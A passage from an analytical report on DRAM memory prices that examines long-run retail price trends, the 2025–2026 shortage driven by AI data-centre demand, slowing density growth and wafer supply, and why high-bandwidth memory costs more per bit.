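| December 2008 ($10.00) | November 2012 ($3.75) | −22% | −24% |
| November 2012 ($3.75) | June 2016 ($2.81) | −8% | −9% |
| June 2016 ($2.81) | July 2019 ($2.81) | 0% | −2% |
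| July 2019 ($2.81) | November 2023 ($1.31) | −16% | −20% |
| **Highs** | | | |
| May 2010 ($24.75) | February 2014 ($9.75) | −22% | −24% |
| February 2014 ($9.75) | December 2017 ($7.25) | −7% | −9% |
| December 2017 ($7.25) | April 2021 ($4.06) | −16% | −18% |
| April 2021 ($4.06) | December 2026 (about $13.60) | +24% | – |
| **Longer periods** | | | |
| November 2012 low | November 2023 low | −9% | −11% |
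| February 2014 high | April 2021 high | −11% | −13% |

The lows and highs agree well up to 2021. By both measures, prices fell about 22% a year around 2010, much more slowly in the middle of the decade, and faster after that. Over the longer periods, the two rates are 9% and 11% a year before adjusting for inflation. These are about a third of the rate between the lows of 2003 and 2008, so the dates AI Impacts chose don't alone explain the slowdown.

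The 9% annual fall in price between the 2012 and 2023 lows is also at the upper end of the 5–9% annual fall that Micron expected in its wafer-processing cost per bit. The agreement is more convincing because the two figures come from entirely different kinds of data, but it doesn't prove much about a single cycle. The low in 2019 was the same as in 2016, and the price then fell by more than half to the 2023 low. Manufacturing technology almost certainly didn't stop and restart in that way.

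Some price lows are deeper than others, and Micron was selling at a loss in mid-2023. If the 2023 price had been 9% higher, enough for Micron to break even, the fall since 2012 would have been 8% a year instead of 9%. This correction is rough because Micron's margin includes flash memory and the 2012 price may need correcting too. But over 11 years, even a sizeable difference in depth between the two lows changes the annual rate by only about one percentage point.

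Each row records a single offer, so chance affects the measured rate of decline more over short periods. The February 2014 high comes from one 4 GB module at $38.99, or $9.75 per gigabyte. A month later, a pair of such modules cost $64.99, or $8.12 per gigabyte. In August, September and November 2014 the price was $8.75 per gigabyte. If the calculation starts in November 2014 instead of February, the annual rate of decline to December 2017 falls from 7% to 6%, while the rate to April 2021 stays at 11%.

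The products also changed. The modules at the highs of 2014 and 2017 were both DDR3, although DDR4 was on sale by 2016. From mid-2019 nearly all the rows are for DDR4, and DDR5 still doesn't appear in April 2025. The cheapest memory is usually from an older family, so McCallum's record lags behind the newest technology and misses the extra cost of introducing a new standard.

Kit sizes grew from 4–8 GB in 2010 to 32–64 GB in 2023. Larger modules spread the cost of the circuit board, packaging and shipping over more gigabytes. Some of the decline in price per gigabyte may therefore come from these savings rather than from cheaper DRAM chips.

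### Retail prices up to December 2026

The shortage has pushed prices far outside the range of earlier cycles. How far depends on the product and on whether one uses the lowest or average price.

A 64 GB DDR5 kit that Geerling bought for $209 earlier in 2025 cost $650 that December (*The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All*, 2025). By August 2026, retail prices had risen 500% in 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*, and 128 GB of DDR5 cost $3,399.

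Prices were still high at the end of the year. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the average US price of a 32 GB DDR5 kit at about $675 in late November. *RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the cheapest 32 GB DDR5-6000 kits were $430–440 in early December, up from about $72 before the shortage.

| Product | Date | Price | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest 32 GB DDR5-6000 kit | before the shortage | $72 | $2.25 |
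| One 64 GB DDR5 kit | earlier in 2025 | $209 | $3.27 |
| The same 64 GB kit | December 2025 | $650 | $10.16 |
| 128 GB of DDR5 | August 2026 | $3,399 | $26.55 |
| Average 32 GB DDR5 kit | November 2026 | $675 | $21.09 |
| Cheapest 32 GB DDR5-6000 kit | December 2026 | $430–440 | $13.44–13.75 |

The average kit costs about 55% more than the cheapest, so mixing the two kinds of price could create a large false trend. Mixing them also changes which past year's prices look similar. The cheapest DDR5 kits of December 2026 cost about as much per gigabyte as the cheapest memory did in late 2010, or in mid-2011 after adjusting for the rise of about half in general prices since then. A chart by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, which TechSpot reported on in August 2026, puts memory back at its 2007 price. That fits the 128 GB kit, since McCallum's price was last above $26.55 in October 2007,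 but McCallum's prices are for the cheapest memory.

Even the last row of highs in the earlier comparison mixes two families, with a DDR4 price for 2021 and a DDR5 price for 2026. Jakobi also gives a DDR4 price of about €280 for 32 GB, or roughly $8–9 per gigabyte depending on whether it includes sales tax. That price puts the rise since April 2021 at 13–16% a year instead of 24%. Either way, the price rose by far more than production costs can explain.

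Contract prices rose about as steeply as retail prices. According to Jakobi, the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from the equivalent of about €8 in October 2025 to over €44 in September 2026. Such a chip holds 2 gigabytes, so the later price is over €22 per gigabyte, compared with about €12.50 for the cheapest finished US kits. Shops may have been selling old stock or modules with cheaper chips. The contract price is much closer to the price of the average kit.

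TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports figures from the market research firm Counterpoint showing that total DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. If shipments are measured in bits, the average price per bit was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Micron's cost per bit probably fell by a few percent over roughly the same year.

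Spot, contract and retail prices don't turn at the same time. Han's *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (2026) reports that contract price increases were slowing in July while DDR5 spot prices kept climbing. Contract prices were still rising by autumn, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast of another 10–15% increase for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter. Retail prices usually follow contract prices by several months, so a peak can have a different date in each record.

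It is too early to call late 2026 the high point of this cycle. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028. Until prices have fallen again, any trend that ends in 2026 mostly reflects the shortage.

### Has the cost per byte been flat for a decade?

*The Future of Memory* makes the strongest claim about stagnation. It describes DRAM's cost per byte as "flat for over a decade" and concludes that scaling has effectively ended. It gives no source for the data in its chart. Shim, Mohr and Levis (2026), in *The Kernel's Write*, repeat the claim and attribute the plateau to the difficulty of making smaller capacitors. They distinguish this plateau from the recent price rise, which they think may end once manufacturers expand production capacity. Philip Levis co-wrote both papers, so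 they are not independent sources.

McCallum's prices contradict the claim if "cost" means what a consumer pays. $49.99 bought 8 GB of DDR3 in April 2015 and 32 GB of DDR4 in April 2025, so the price per gigabyte fell by three-quarters in ten years, or 13% a year. These dates exaggerate the trend somewhat because prices in April 2015 were still falling from their 2014 high. Between the lows of 2012 and 2023, the price per gigabyte still fell by 65%.

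The claim does hold for part of the decade. The cheapest memory cost $2.81 per gigabyte in June 2016, in July 2019 and again in October 2020, so the best available price had not improved in more than four years. The price in July 2021 ($4.00) was slightly higher than the low of November 2012, almost nine years earlier. A paper written in 2021 could have described prices as flat with some justification, but prices then fell by two-thirds in little more than two years.

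Long charts also make the recent decline look flatter than it is. On a logarithmic chart of McCallum's whole series, the drop from $3.75 in 2012 to $1.31 in 2023 takes up only 4% of the height, even though it gave buyers nearly three times as much memory for their money.

Shim and colleagues also point out that DRAM now makes up over half the cost of servers at Microsoft Azure and Meta. This is a problem for data centres, but memory's share of server cost can rise even while the cost per byte falls. If a company doubles the memory in each server while the price per gigabyte falls by 30%, it spends 40% more on memory per server. Memory's share then rises unless spending on other parts grows at least as fast. Shim and colleagues give growing demand for memory as one of the two reasons for the rising share.

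McCallum's record of consumer prices can't rule out a plateau in the server market, where buyers pay contract prices for different modules, often with higher capacities. Establishing a plateau there would require contract prices for comparable server modules over several cycles. It would also require evidence that production costs had stopped falling, because the two papers attribute the plateau to technology. Micron's figures and Jones's cost model both suggest that production costs kept falling.

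Ma and Patterson come to the opposite conclusion about recent years. They find that the cost of DDR4 capacity fell to 0.54 times its 2022 level by 2025, and the cost of its bandwidth to 0.45 times. The first figure follows from prices in their appendix, where a 32 GB DDR4 kit fell from $92.99 in January 2022 to $49.99 in April 2025, or 17% a year.

This disproves the claim that prices were flat in those years, but it is no better a measure of long-run progress, because January 2022 was less than a year after a market high and April 2025 was soon after a market low. From November 2023 to April 2025, the price in the same record rose by 19%. DDR4 was also a mature product with a successor already on sale. By December 2026, it cost about three times as much per gigabyte as in January 2022. Ma and Patterson acknowledge that prices surged in 2026 but expect ordinary DRAM prices to keep falling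 in the long term.

The present shortage could also lend false support to the plateau claim. McCallum lists a price of $12.50 per gigabyte for December 2010, slightly less than the cheapest DDR5 kits cost in 2026. A price chart ending in 2026 would suggest that DRAM has made no progress since 2010, even though bit density has risen several-fold and production costs have fallen.

The next market low will be a better test of whether costs are still falling. If they keep falling by 5–9% a year, a low in late 2028 as deep as that of 2023 would bring the cheapest memory to about $0.80–1.00 per gigabyte. If they have stopped falling, the price would be around $1.30. A low that deep may come later, however. Jakobi reports that some market observers think prices could fall by 50–75% if orders for AI servers decline, but even a 75% fall from the cheapest DDR5 price of December 2026 would leave a gigabyte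 at about $3.40.

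## How slow density growth affects supply and shortages

Slow density growth limits how much manufacturers can increase DRAM supply without building new factories. It can't explain why prices rose when they did, however. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM sold for nearly four times as much per bit as a year earlier, but density had been growing at about 13% a year since 2017, through both the glut of 2023 and the shortage that followed.

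### Wafers and bits per wafer

The number of bits manufacturers produce is the number of wafers they process times the working bits on each, so:

1 + growth in bits = (1 + growth in wafers) × (1 + growth in bits per wafer)

Suppose demand for bits grows 20% a year, about the increase in shipments that Micron forecast for 2026, and bits per wafer grow as fast as density. If density rises 40% a year, manufacturers need 14% fewer wafers after one year (1.20 ÷ 1.40 = 0.857). If it rises 13%, they need 6% more (1.20 ÷ 1.13 = 1.062).

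| Time | Wafers needed, density +40% a year | Wafers needed, density +13% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% fewer | 6% more |
| 2 years | 27% fewer | 13% more |
| 5 years | 54% fewer | 35% more |

A 35% increase would add 350,000 wafers a month for every million the industry processes today, which would take almost five factories of the size Jones assumes in his cost model.

The 40% column understates how much wafer production had to grow in the past, because demand for bits also grows faster when they get cheaper quickly. The need for wafers depends on the gap between growth in demand and growth in density. If demand rises 50% a year, manufacturers need 7% more wafers each year even with density growing at 40%. They built many factories in the years of fast scaling, and Patel and colleagues count roughly 50 plans for new ones in 1995 and 1996 alone.

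Average bits per wafer also rise more slowly than density at the newest node, because manufacturers convert their production gradually. If a 1γ wafer holds 30% more bits than a 1β wafer, and 1γ's share of Micron's wafers rises from 10% to 50% in a year while the rest are 1β, the average rises by about 12%. In its December 2025 remarks, Micron expected its DRAM shipments to grow by about 20% in 2026, with 1γ as the main source of growth. On these assumptions, the remaining 7% or so would have to come from more wafers, better yields or existing stock. New nodes therefore still provide much of the growth in supply, but less than the industry now needs.

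### Why shortages could last longer

Micron argues that slower scaling makes shortages harder to end. In June 2026 it told investors that bit growth from new nodes was slowing, so the industry needed more cleanroom space and new factories, according to Moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. In March, its operations chief, Manish Bhatia, said that DRAM, unlike flash memory, has needed new wafer capacity to meet long-term demand, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*.

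Factories take years to build. Micron planned to start work on its second Idaho factory in 2026 and expects the first wafers in late 2028. In January 2026, it broke ground on a New York factory that should add to supply in 2030 or later.

An example shows how much density could matter in the meantime. Suppose demand jumps to 25% above supply, then grows 20% a year, and manufacturers can't add any wafers. With density growing 40% a year, supply catches up in about 17 months:

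ln 1.25 ÷ ln(1.40 ÷ 1.20) = 1.4 years

With density growing 13% a year, supply never catches up. After two years, demand is 41% above supply, and only new factories or a fall in demand can close the gap. (In a real market, higher prices would force some buyers out long before then.)

Slow density growth should also make gluts milder. Patel and colleagues point out that manufacturers keep moving to new nodes when demand weakens, which adds bits to a market that already has too many. If demand grows only 5% in a bad year and the number of wafers stays the same, a 40% rise in density increases supply relative to demand by 33%, while a 13% rise increases it by only 8%.

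### Earlier shortages

In the cycle that Fortune (2026) describes, high memory prices lead manufacturers to invest too much, the extra supply drives prices down, and manufacturers cut back until the next shortage. Patel and colleagues describe four earlier rounds:

| Shortage | Source of demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | Windows PCs, with about four times as much memory as older PCs | New factories and better yields; prices fell more than 60% |
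| 2009–2010 | Smartphones and early cloud data centres | Contract prices fell 46% from their peak by November 2010 |
| 2017–2018 | Cloud servers with more memory | Manufacturers expanded while cloud companies bought less |
| 2020–2021 | Pandemic demand for computers, plus duplicate orders | The slump of 2023 |

(The 2010 price they quote, $46.50 for "DDR3 2Gb", must be for a 2-gigabyte module. A 2-gigabit chip at that price would have cost $186 per gigabyte, when the cheapest retail memory cost about $25.)

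Slow density growth does not appear to make shortages last longer, since the 2017–2018 shortage was no longer than the one in the 1990s, when density was growing much faster. In McCallum's retail record, prices rose from mid-2016 to December 2017 and were back at their old low by July 2019, three years after the rise began. In December 1995, a megabyte still cost more than it had in October 1992, more than three years earlier. According to Patel and colleagues, earlier booms generally turned within one or two years.

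Two cycles are a weak test, because demand jumped by different amounts and the jumps ended for different reasons. In 2018 and 2019, cloud companies cut their purchases just as new supply arrived. Without that cut, the shortage might well have lasted longer. But the episode shows that manufacturers could still produce a glut when density was growing slowly.

### The shortage since late 2025

Total DRAM revenue more than quadrupled in a year, according to TrendForce's quarterly figures. It started at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when manufacturers had almost no stock left (TelecomLead, *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025*), and rose 29.4% the next quarter (I-Connect007, *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*). The 2026 figures come from three Evertiq articles published that year, *DRAM prices surge*, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2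 as supply lags demand* and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change from previous quarter | Prices and shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% | Manufacturers' stocks near zero by the end |
| Q4 2025 | about $53.6 billion | +29% | Micron's prices up about 17%, its bit shipments down about 4% |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | +81% | Contract prices for conventional DRAM up 93–98% |
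| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +60% | Bit shipments up modestly |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% | Contract prices for conventional DRAM up an estimated 13–18% |

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 are similar. It puts revenue at nearly $200 billion, up 369% from a year earlier, and the average price at $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte. TechRadar reports that server modules cost about $1 per gigabit at the 2018 peak.

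Counterpoint also reports that bit shipments grew about 4%, which 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* specifies is growth over the previous quarter. TechRadar treats the 4% as annual growth, like the 369% rise in revenue, which would make the average price per bit 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Micron expected industry shipments to rise by a low-to-mid 20s percentage in 2026. If third-quarter shipments were 20–25% higher than a year earlier, the average price per bit was 3.8 to 3.9 times as high. This average includes HBM, so it is not the price of any one product.

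Price increases have slowed since the spring, but TrendForce expects them to continue through 2027. Its November forecast for conventional DRAM, which EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports, is:

| Quarter | Expected price change |
|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% |

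Together, these changes would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 19% and 51% higher than in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expects smaller increases and stable prices from about mid-2027. Such forecasts change quickly. Less than two weeks earlier, TrendForce had expected price increases to accelerate in the first quarter of 2027.

Forecasts of supply conflict too. TrendForce expected bit shipments to grow in the fourth quarter of 2026, but Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. A fall that large in total output is hard to believe while factories are running and new nodes are increasing bit output. The sources may mean the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

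### Memory's share of cloud spending

TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that DRAM and flash together will take up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expects total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

These forecasts imply that spending on memory will rise 117% in 2027 (1.50 × 0.68 ÷ 0.47 = 2.17), while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, will fall 9% (1.50 × 0.32 ÷ 0.53 = 0.91). A fall during a large expansion of data centres would be surprising, so the 68% looks doubtful, though the 47% doesn't depend on that forecast.

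Most of the increase in memory's share comes from its price. If memory cost a third as much and the companies bought the same equipment, its share in 2026 would be about 23% instead of 47%.

### AI demand and HBM

AI has raised demand for ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Micron expected data centres to receive more than twice as many bits of memory in 2026 as in 2024. Part of the reason is agentic AI, in which models carry out long tasks by running other programs, much of the time on general-purpose processors (CPUs) that use ordinary DRAM. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), Counterpoint found that cloud AI systems used to have four graphics processors for every CPU and now have two. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

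DDR revenue rose 500% in a year and LPDDR revenue rose nearly 400%, while HBM revenue only about doubled. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices in the second quarter were lower than a year earlier. HBM prices therefore did little to raise the average DRAM price.

HBM takes wafers away from other products. According to S&P Global (2026), an HBM bit needs more than three times as much wafer capacity as an ordinary DRAM bit, and the ratio is rising with each generation. If HBM's share of all DRAM wafers rises from 15% to 20% in a year and the total number of wafers stays the same, ordinary DRAM gets 6% fewer wafers. A 13% gain in bits per wafer then increases the supply of ordinary DRAM by only 6% (0.80 ÷ 0.85 × 1.13 = 1.06). A shift of this size can cancel about half of a year's density growth.

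Manufacturers could not easily reverse that shift when ordinary DRAM became more profitable. By December 2025, Micron had already agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026.

### Investment, suppliers and contracts

Manufacturers entered the boom with too few factories partly because earlier slumps had made them cautious. Patel and colleagues write that after the slump of 2018–2019, most manufacturers invested in new nodes and better productivity at existing sites instead of large new factories. The losses of 2023 gave them another reason to hold back. This caution limited supply more than it would have when density was growing quickly, because the same investment in new nodes no longer added as many bits.

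Micron has since raised its planned spending for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion, and by June to about $27 billion. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, and most of the increase will go into building factories, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会*. Little of this spending can relieve the shortage before 2028. The first new Idaho factory should produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and Counterpoint doesn't expect the industry's main new factories to start production until 2028.

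The industry is also far more concentrated than in the mid-1990s, when it had about 20 significant manufacturers. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of revenue. When all three are cautious about expanding supply, buyers have few other suppliers to turn to. But concentration can't explain the timing of the price rise either, since the same three companies dominated the market during the 2023 slump.

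The shortage began before the long-term contracts were signed, so they could not have started it. In December 2025 Micron was still negotiating its contracts. By June 2026 it had signed 16, covering about 20% of its DRAM volume. They typically run for five years, or three for automotive customers. Customers have to pay for the agreed quantities whether or not they take them. The largest contracts also set a minimum price and cap the price of existing products at the market level of the second quarter of 2026. By the autumn Micron had 26 contracts, and customers had committed to buy more than 75% of its 2027 output.

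The price caps in the contracts now slow price increases. TrendForce estimates that the caps cover nearly half the volume customers buy. However, the output committed to these contracts leaves less for other buyers, which probably keeps spot prices high. The minimum prices could also delay the next fall in prices, at least for contract buyers. But guaranteed sales make building factories less risky, so the contracts may increase supply by the end of the decade.

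### How much of the price rise slow density growth explains

Slow density growth can raise prices by making bits more expensive to produce or by limiting how many bits manufacturers can supply. The effect through production costs is small. If Micron's average price per bit in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 is set to 100, its production cost per bit was about 54. A year later, assuming shipments grew 20%, the price was about 400 and the cost about 52. If the cost had instead fallen by 29%, as it did in the ITRS era, it would have been about 39. Passing that entire difference on to customers would have removed less than 5% of the price increase. These figures are rough because Micron's revenue includes flash, but no plausible correction would make production cost a major cause.

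The effect through supply could be much larger. Suppose bits per wafer had risen 40% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, with no change in the number of wafers. Supply would have grown 40% instead of about 20%, so buyers would have had 17% more bits. How far this would have lowered the price depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1%. If elasticity is constant:

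price with extra supply = actual price ÷ 1.17^(1 ÷ elasticity)

| Elasticity | Price compared with a year earlier | Share of the actual rise avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Actual supply | 3.9 times | – |
| 1 | 3.4 times | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 times | 36% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 times | 62% |

Nobody has a reliable figure for the price elasticity of DRAM demand. Cloud companies kept ordering as prices quadrupled, which suggests it was well below 1. PC and phone makers were less able to absorb the increase, and their shipments fell by about 20%. If the elasticity was 0.5, faster density growth would have prevented about a third of the price rise.

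That third is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The calculation assumes that a new node reaches all production within a year and that manufacturers would have had as many wafers as they do now. If density had grown 40% a year for a decade, manufacturers would have built fewer factories, and customers would have used more memory because it was cheaper. The industry might then have entered the AI boom with no more spare capacity than it actually had.

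Flash memory prices have risen more steeply than DRAM prices, even though flash's cost per bit has been falling about twice as fast. If slow scaling were the main cause of the shortage, flash prices should have risen much less. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that flash revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was around 400% higher than a year earlier, on 14% more bits, so the price per bit was about 4.4 times as high. The two markets are not fully independent, since Micron says manufacturers have been moving cleanroom space from flash to DRAM. But AI data centres also need far more flash, and Evertiq reports that TrendForce expected demand for bits in data-centre drives to grow by more than 80% in 2026. A surge in demand that manufacturers had not built for explains both price rises better than slow DRAM scaling does.

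Slow density growth probably matters more for how long the shortage lasts. If TrendForce is right, prices will have risen for more than two years by the end of 2027, longer than in most earlier booms. Relying on new factories may also make memory more expensive to produce. Micron said in June that it expects its average DRAM cost per bit to rise because customers are moving to more complex products and because so much new factory capacity is starting up. If costs do rise, part of the price increase could outlast the shortage.

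## Why high-bandwidth memory costs more per bit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) costs roughly three times as much per bit to make as ordinary DRAM, mainly because each wafer yields far fewer usable bits. Its price follows this cost only loosely. In mid-2025 HBM sold for more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, but a year later their prices per bit were about the same. HBM contracts are confidential, so all the prices below are estimates.

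### Half the density from the same cells

An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 thin DRAM chips on top of a base chip. The cells are much like those in DDR memory, and the main difference is in the circuits around them.

Signals and power travel up a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack through metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs). A stack has more than 1,200 vertical wires for signals, plus others for power, and they take up a lot of area that could otherwise hold cells.

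High bandwidth also requires space on the chip. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, which are blocks of cells that can work independently, compared with 32 on a DDR5 chip. Running many banks at once requires more data paths and power wiring. One HBM3E chip can deliver 256 gigabytes per second, 32 times as much as a DDR5 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*.

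Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, compare two SK hynix chips from the 1z node. The DDR4 chip is 85% denser than the HBM3 chip:

| Chip | Node | Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Relative to HBM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix HBM3 | 1z | 0.16 | 1 |
| SK hynix DDR4 | 1z | 0.296 | 1.85 |
| Micron DDR5 | 1z | 0.241 | 1.51 |
| SK hynix DDR5 | 1y | 0.213 | 1.33 |

SK hynix's first DDR5 chip is a third denser than its HBM3, even though the DDR5 chip was made on an older node. If the HBM3 cells are the same size as those in the 1z DDR4 chip, they cover only 34% of the HBM3 chip, compared with 64% of the DDR4 chip. At HBM3's density, 16 gigabits take up 100 mm², whereas Choe measured 66.26 mm² for Micron's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip.

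### The base chip and stacking losses

The base chip connects the stack to the processor and has no memory cells. In HBM4, some manufacturers make it with a logic process, which costs more. TrendForce also attributes HBM4's higher cost to larger DRAM chips, which need room for many more data connections.

A taller stack spreads the cost of the base chip over more memory. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that 8-layer stacks will cost 10–20% more per gigabyte than 12-layer stacks for this reason. If every DRAM layer has the same price, this estimate implies that the base chip and other fixed items make up 20–40% of the price of a 12-layer stack. That seems high for the base chip alone, so the fixed share may also include packaging, testing or profit.

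Taller stacks also fail more often. If each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, the share of good stacks is 0.99 to the power of the number of layers:

| DRAM layers | Good stacks at 99% per layer | Good stacks at 98% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 85% |
| 12 | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 85% | 72% |

One bad bond can waste a whole stack of working chips. Patel, Xie and Bennett give a stack yield of 87% for 12 layers at 99% yield per layer, though the correct figure is slightly higher. Real losses may rise faster than a constant yield per layer would imply, because small amounts of unevenness in each layer add up.

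Patel, Xie and Bennett think yield losses are a bigger problem during wafer processing, before the chips are stacked. One difficulty is getting enough power to the upper chips, especially when they refresh their cells. SK hynix used almost six times as many through-silicon vias in HBM3E, which reduced the voltage lost on the way up by up to 75%.

HBM wafers also need extra processing. Manufacturers etch the TSVs, fill them with metal, grind the wafer thin enough to expose them, and add tiny solder bumps to both sides.

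### Wafer area per bit

By Micron's estimate, HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, and the company's Raghu Sreeramaneni said in August 2026 that the gap was growing with each generation. Lower density alone doesn't explain a factor of three. A rough calculation for a 12-layer stack shows what else might contribute:

| Cause | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lower density (SK hynix, 1z) | 1.85 | 1.85 |
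| One base chip for every 12 DRAM chips | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Stacking losses at 99% per layer | 1.13 | 2.3 |
| Remainder | 1.33 | 3.0 |

The remainder could come from lower yield before stacking, and a yield three-quarters that of ordinary DRAM would be enough. HBM3E may also have a larger density penalty than HBM3. This calculation treats the base chip as if it came from a DRAM wafer.

Some manufacturers also use older nodes for HBM. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) found 1a chips in Samsung's HBM3E, although the company was already making phone memory on the denser 1b node.

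TrendForce's production estimates allow a separate check. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) gives HBM's share of both wafers and bits. The wafers needed per HBM bit, relative to ordinary DRAM, are:

(HBM's wafer share ÷ other DRAM's wafer share) ÷ (HBM's bit share ÷ other DRAM's bit share)

| Year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Relative wafers per bit |
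|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

These ratios are close to Micron's factor of three but slightly below TrendForce's own November 2026 figure of three to four. The wafer shares are for the end of each year. If the bit shares are full-year averages, the true ratios are lower, because HBM's share is rising.

If the ratio of ordinary DRAM's bits per wafer to HBM's really rose from 2.5 to 2.9, HBM barely became denser in 2026. A 13% rise in ordinary DRAM's bits per wafer would leave HBM's almost unchanged (1.13 × 2.52 ÷ 2.85 = 1.00). Rounding could account for much of the ratio's increase, but the increase fits Micron's statement that the gap is widening.

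### Prices in 2026 and 2027

TrendForce puts the average HBM price at $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and expects it to reach $3.70 in 2027, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. These prices are equivalent to about $13 and $30 per gigabyte.

| Product | Period | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HBM | 2026 | $1.67 | $13.36 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | at least $2.05 | at least $16.40 |
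| Older HBM, mostly HBM3E | 2026 | up to about $1.50 | up to about $12 |
| All HBM | 2027 forecast | $3.70 | $29.60 |
| HBM4 | 2027 forecast | $3–5.50 | $24–44 |
| HBM4E | asking price | at least $5 | at least $40 |

The price for older HBM is calculated from the overall average of $1.67. HBM4 makes up 31% of shipments in 2026, so if TrendForce counts shipments in bits, the other 69% must average $1.50 or less.

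Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a higher figure for HBM3E of about $15 per gigabyte, based on an estimated cost of $2,900 for the 192 gigabytes in Nvidia's B200 accelerator. The two figures may be for different contract years.

Outside estimates of HBM prices are hard to check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that manufacturers don't consistently report HBM revenue. It gets its HBM prices from analysts.

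### How the premium over ordinary DRAM disappeared

Buyers pay extra for HBM because of its bandwidth. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, an HBM4 stack provides 34 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte of capacity, while a DDR5 module provides 0.8. Even at five times the price per gigabyte, HBM would offer more than eight times as much bandwidth per dollar. According to ServeTheHome, a server hardware site, SK hynix accepts that HBM costs more per gigabyte but argues that it saves space, power and operating costs.

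The premium changed dramatically between 2024 and 2026:

| Period | HBM price per bit relative to ordinary DRAM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3 times or more | Patel and colleagues, compared with DDR5 |
| Q2 2025 | over 4 times | TrendForce, HBM3E compared with DDR5 |
| Q2 2026 | about equal | TechInsights |
| Q3 2026 | about 0.9 times | calculated from TrendForce and Counterpoint prices |
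| 2027 | 1.4–1.6 times | calculated from forecasts |

The Q2 2025 figure comes from TrendForce (2025). TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) puts the earlier premium over server DDR5 at four to five times and forecasts a fall to one to two times by the end of 2026. The premium shrank sooner than that, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found HBM selling at almost the same price as conventional DRAM, even though it cost about three times as much to make.

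The third-quarter ratio compares HBM's average price for 2026 with the $1.90 per gigabit that Counterpoint gives for all DRAM. HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits, so excluding it raises the average only to about $1.92. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware still described HBM as about five times as expensive as DDR5, but that ratio matches the market before ordinary DRAM prices rose.

HBM missed most of that rise because suppliers set its prices once a year. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power and early HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025. Suppliers later renegotiated some contracts, but ordinary DRAM prices rose much faster. From the first quarter of 2026, suppliers earned more from a wafer of DDR5 for 64-gigabyte server modules than from a wafer of HBM.

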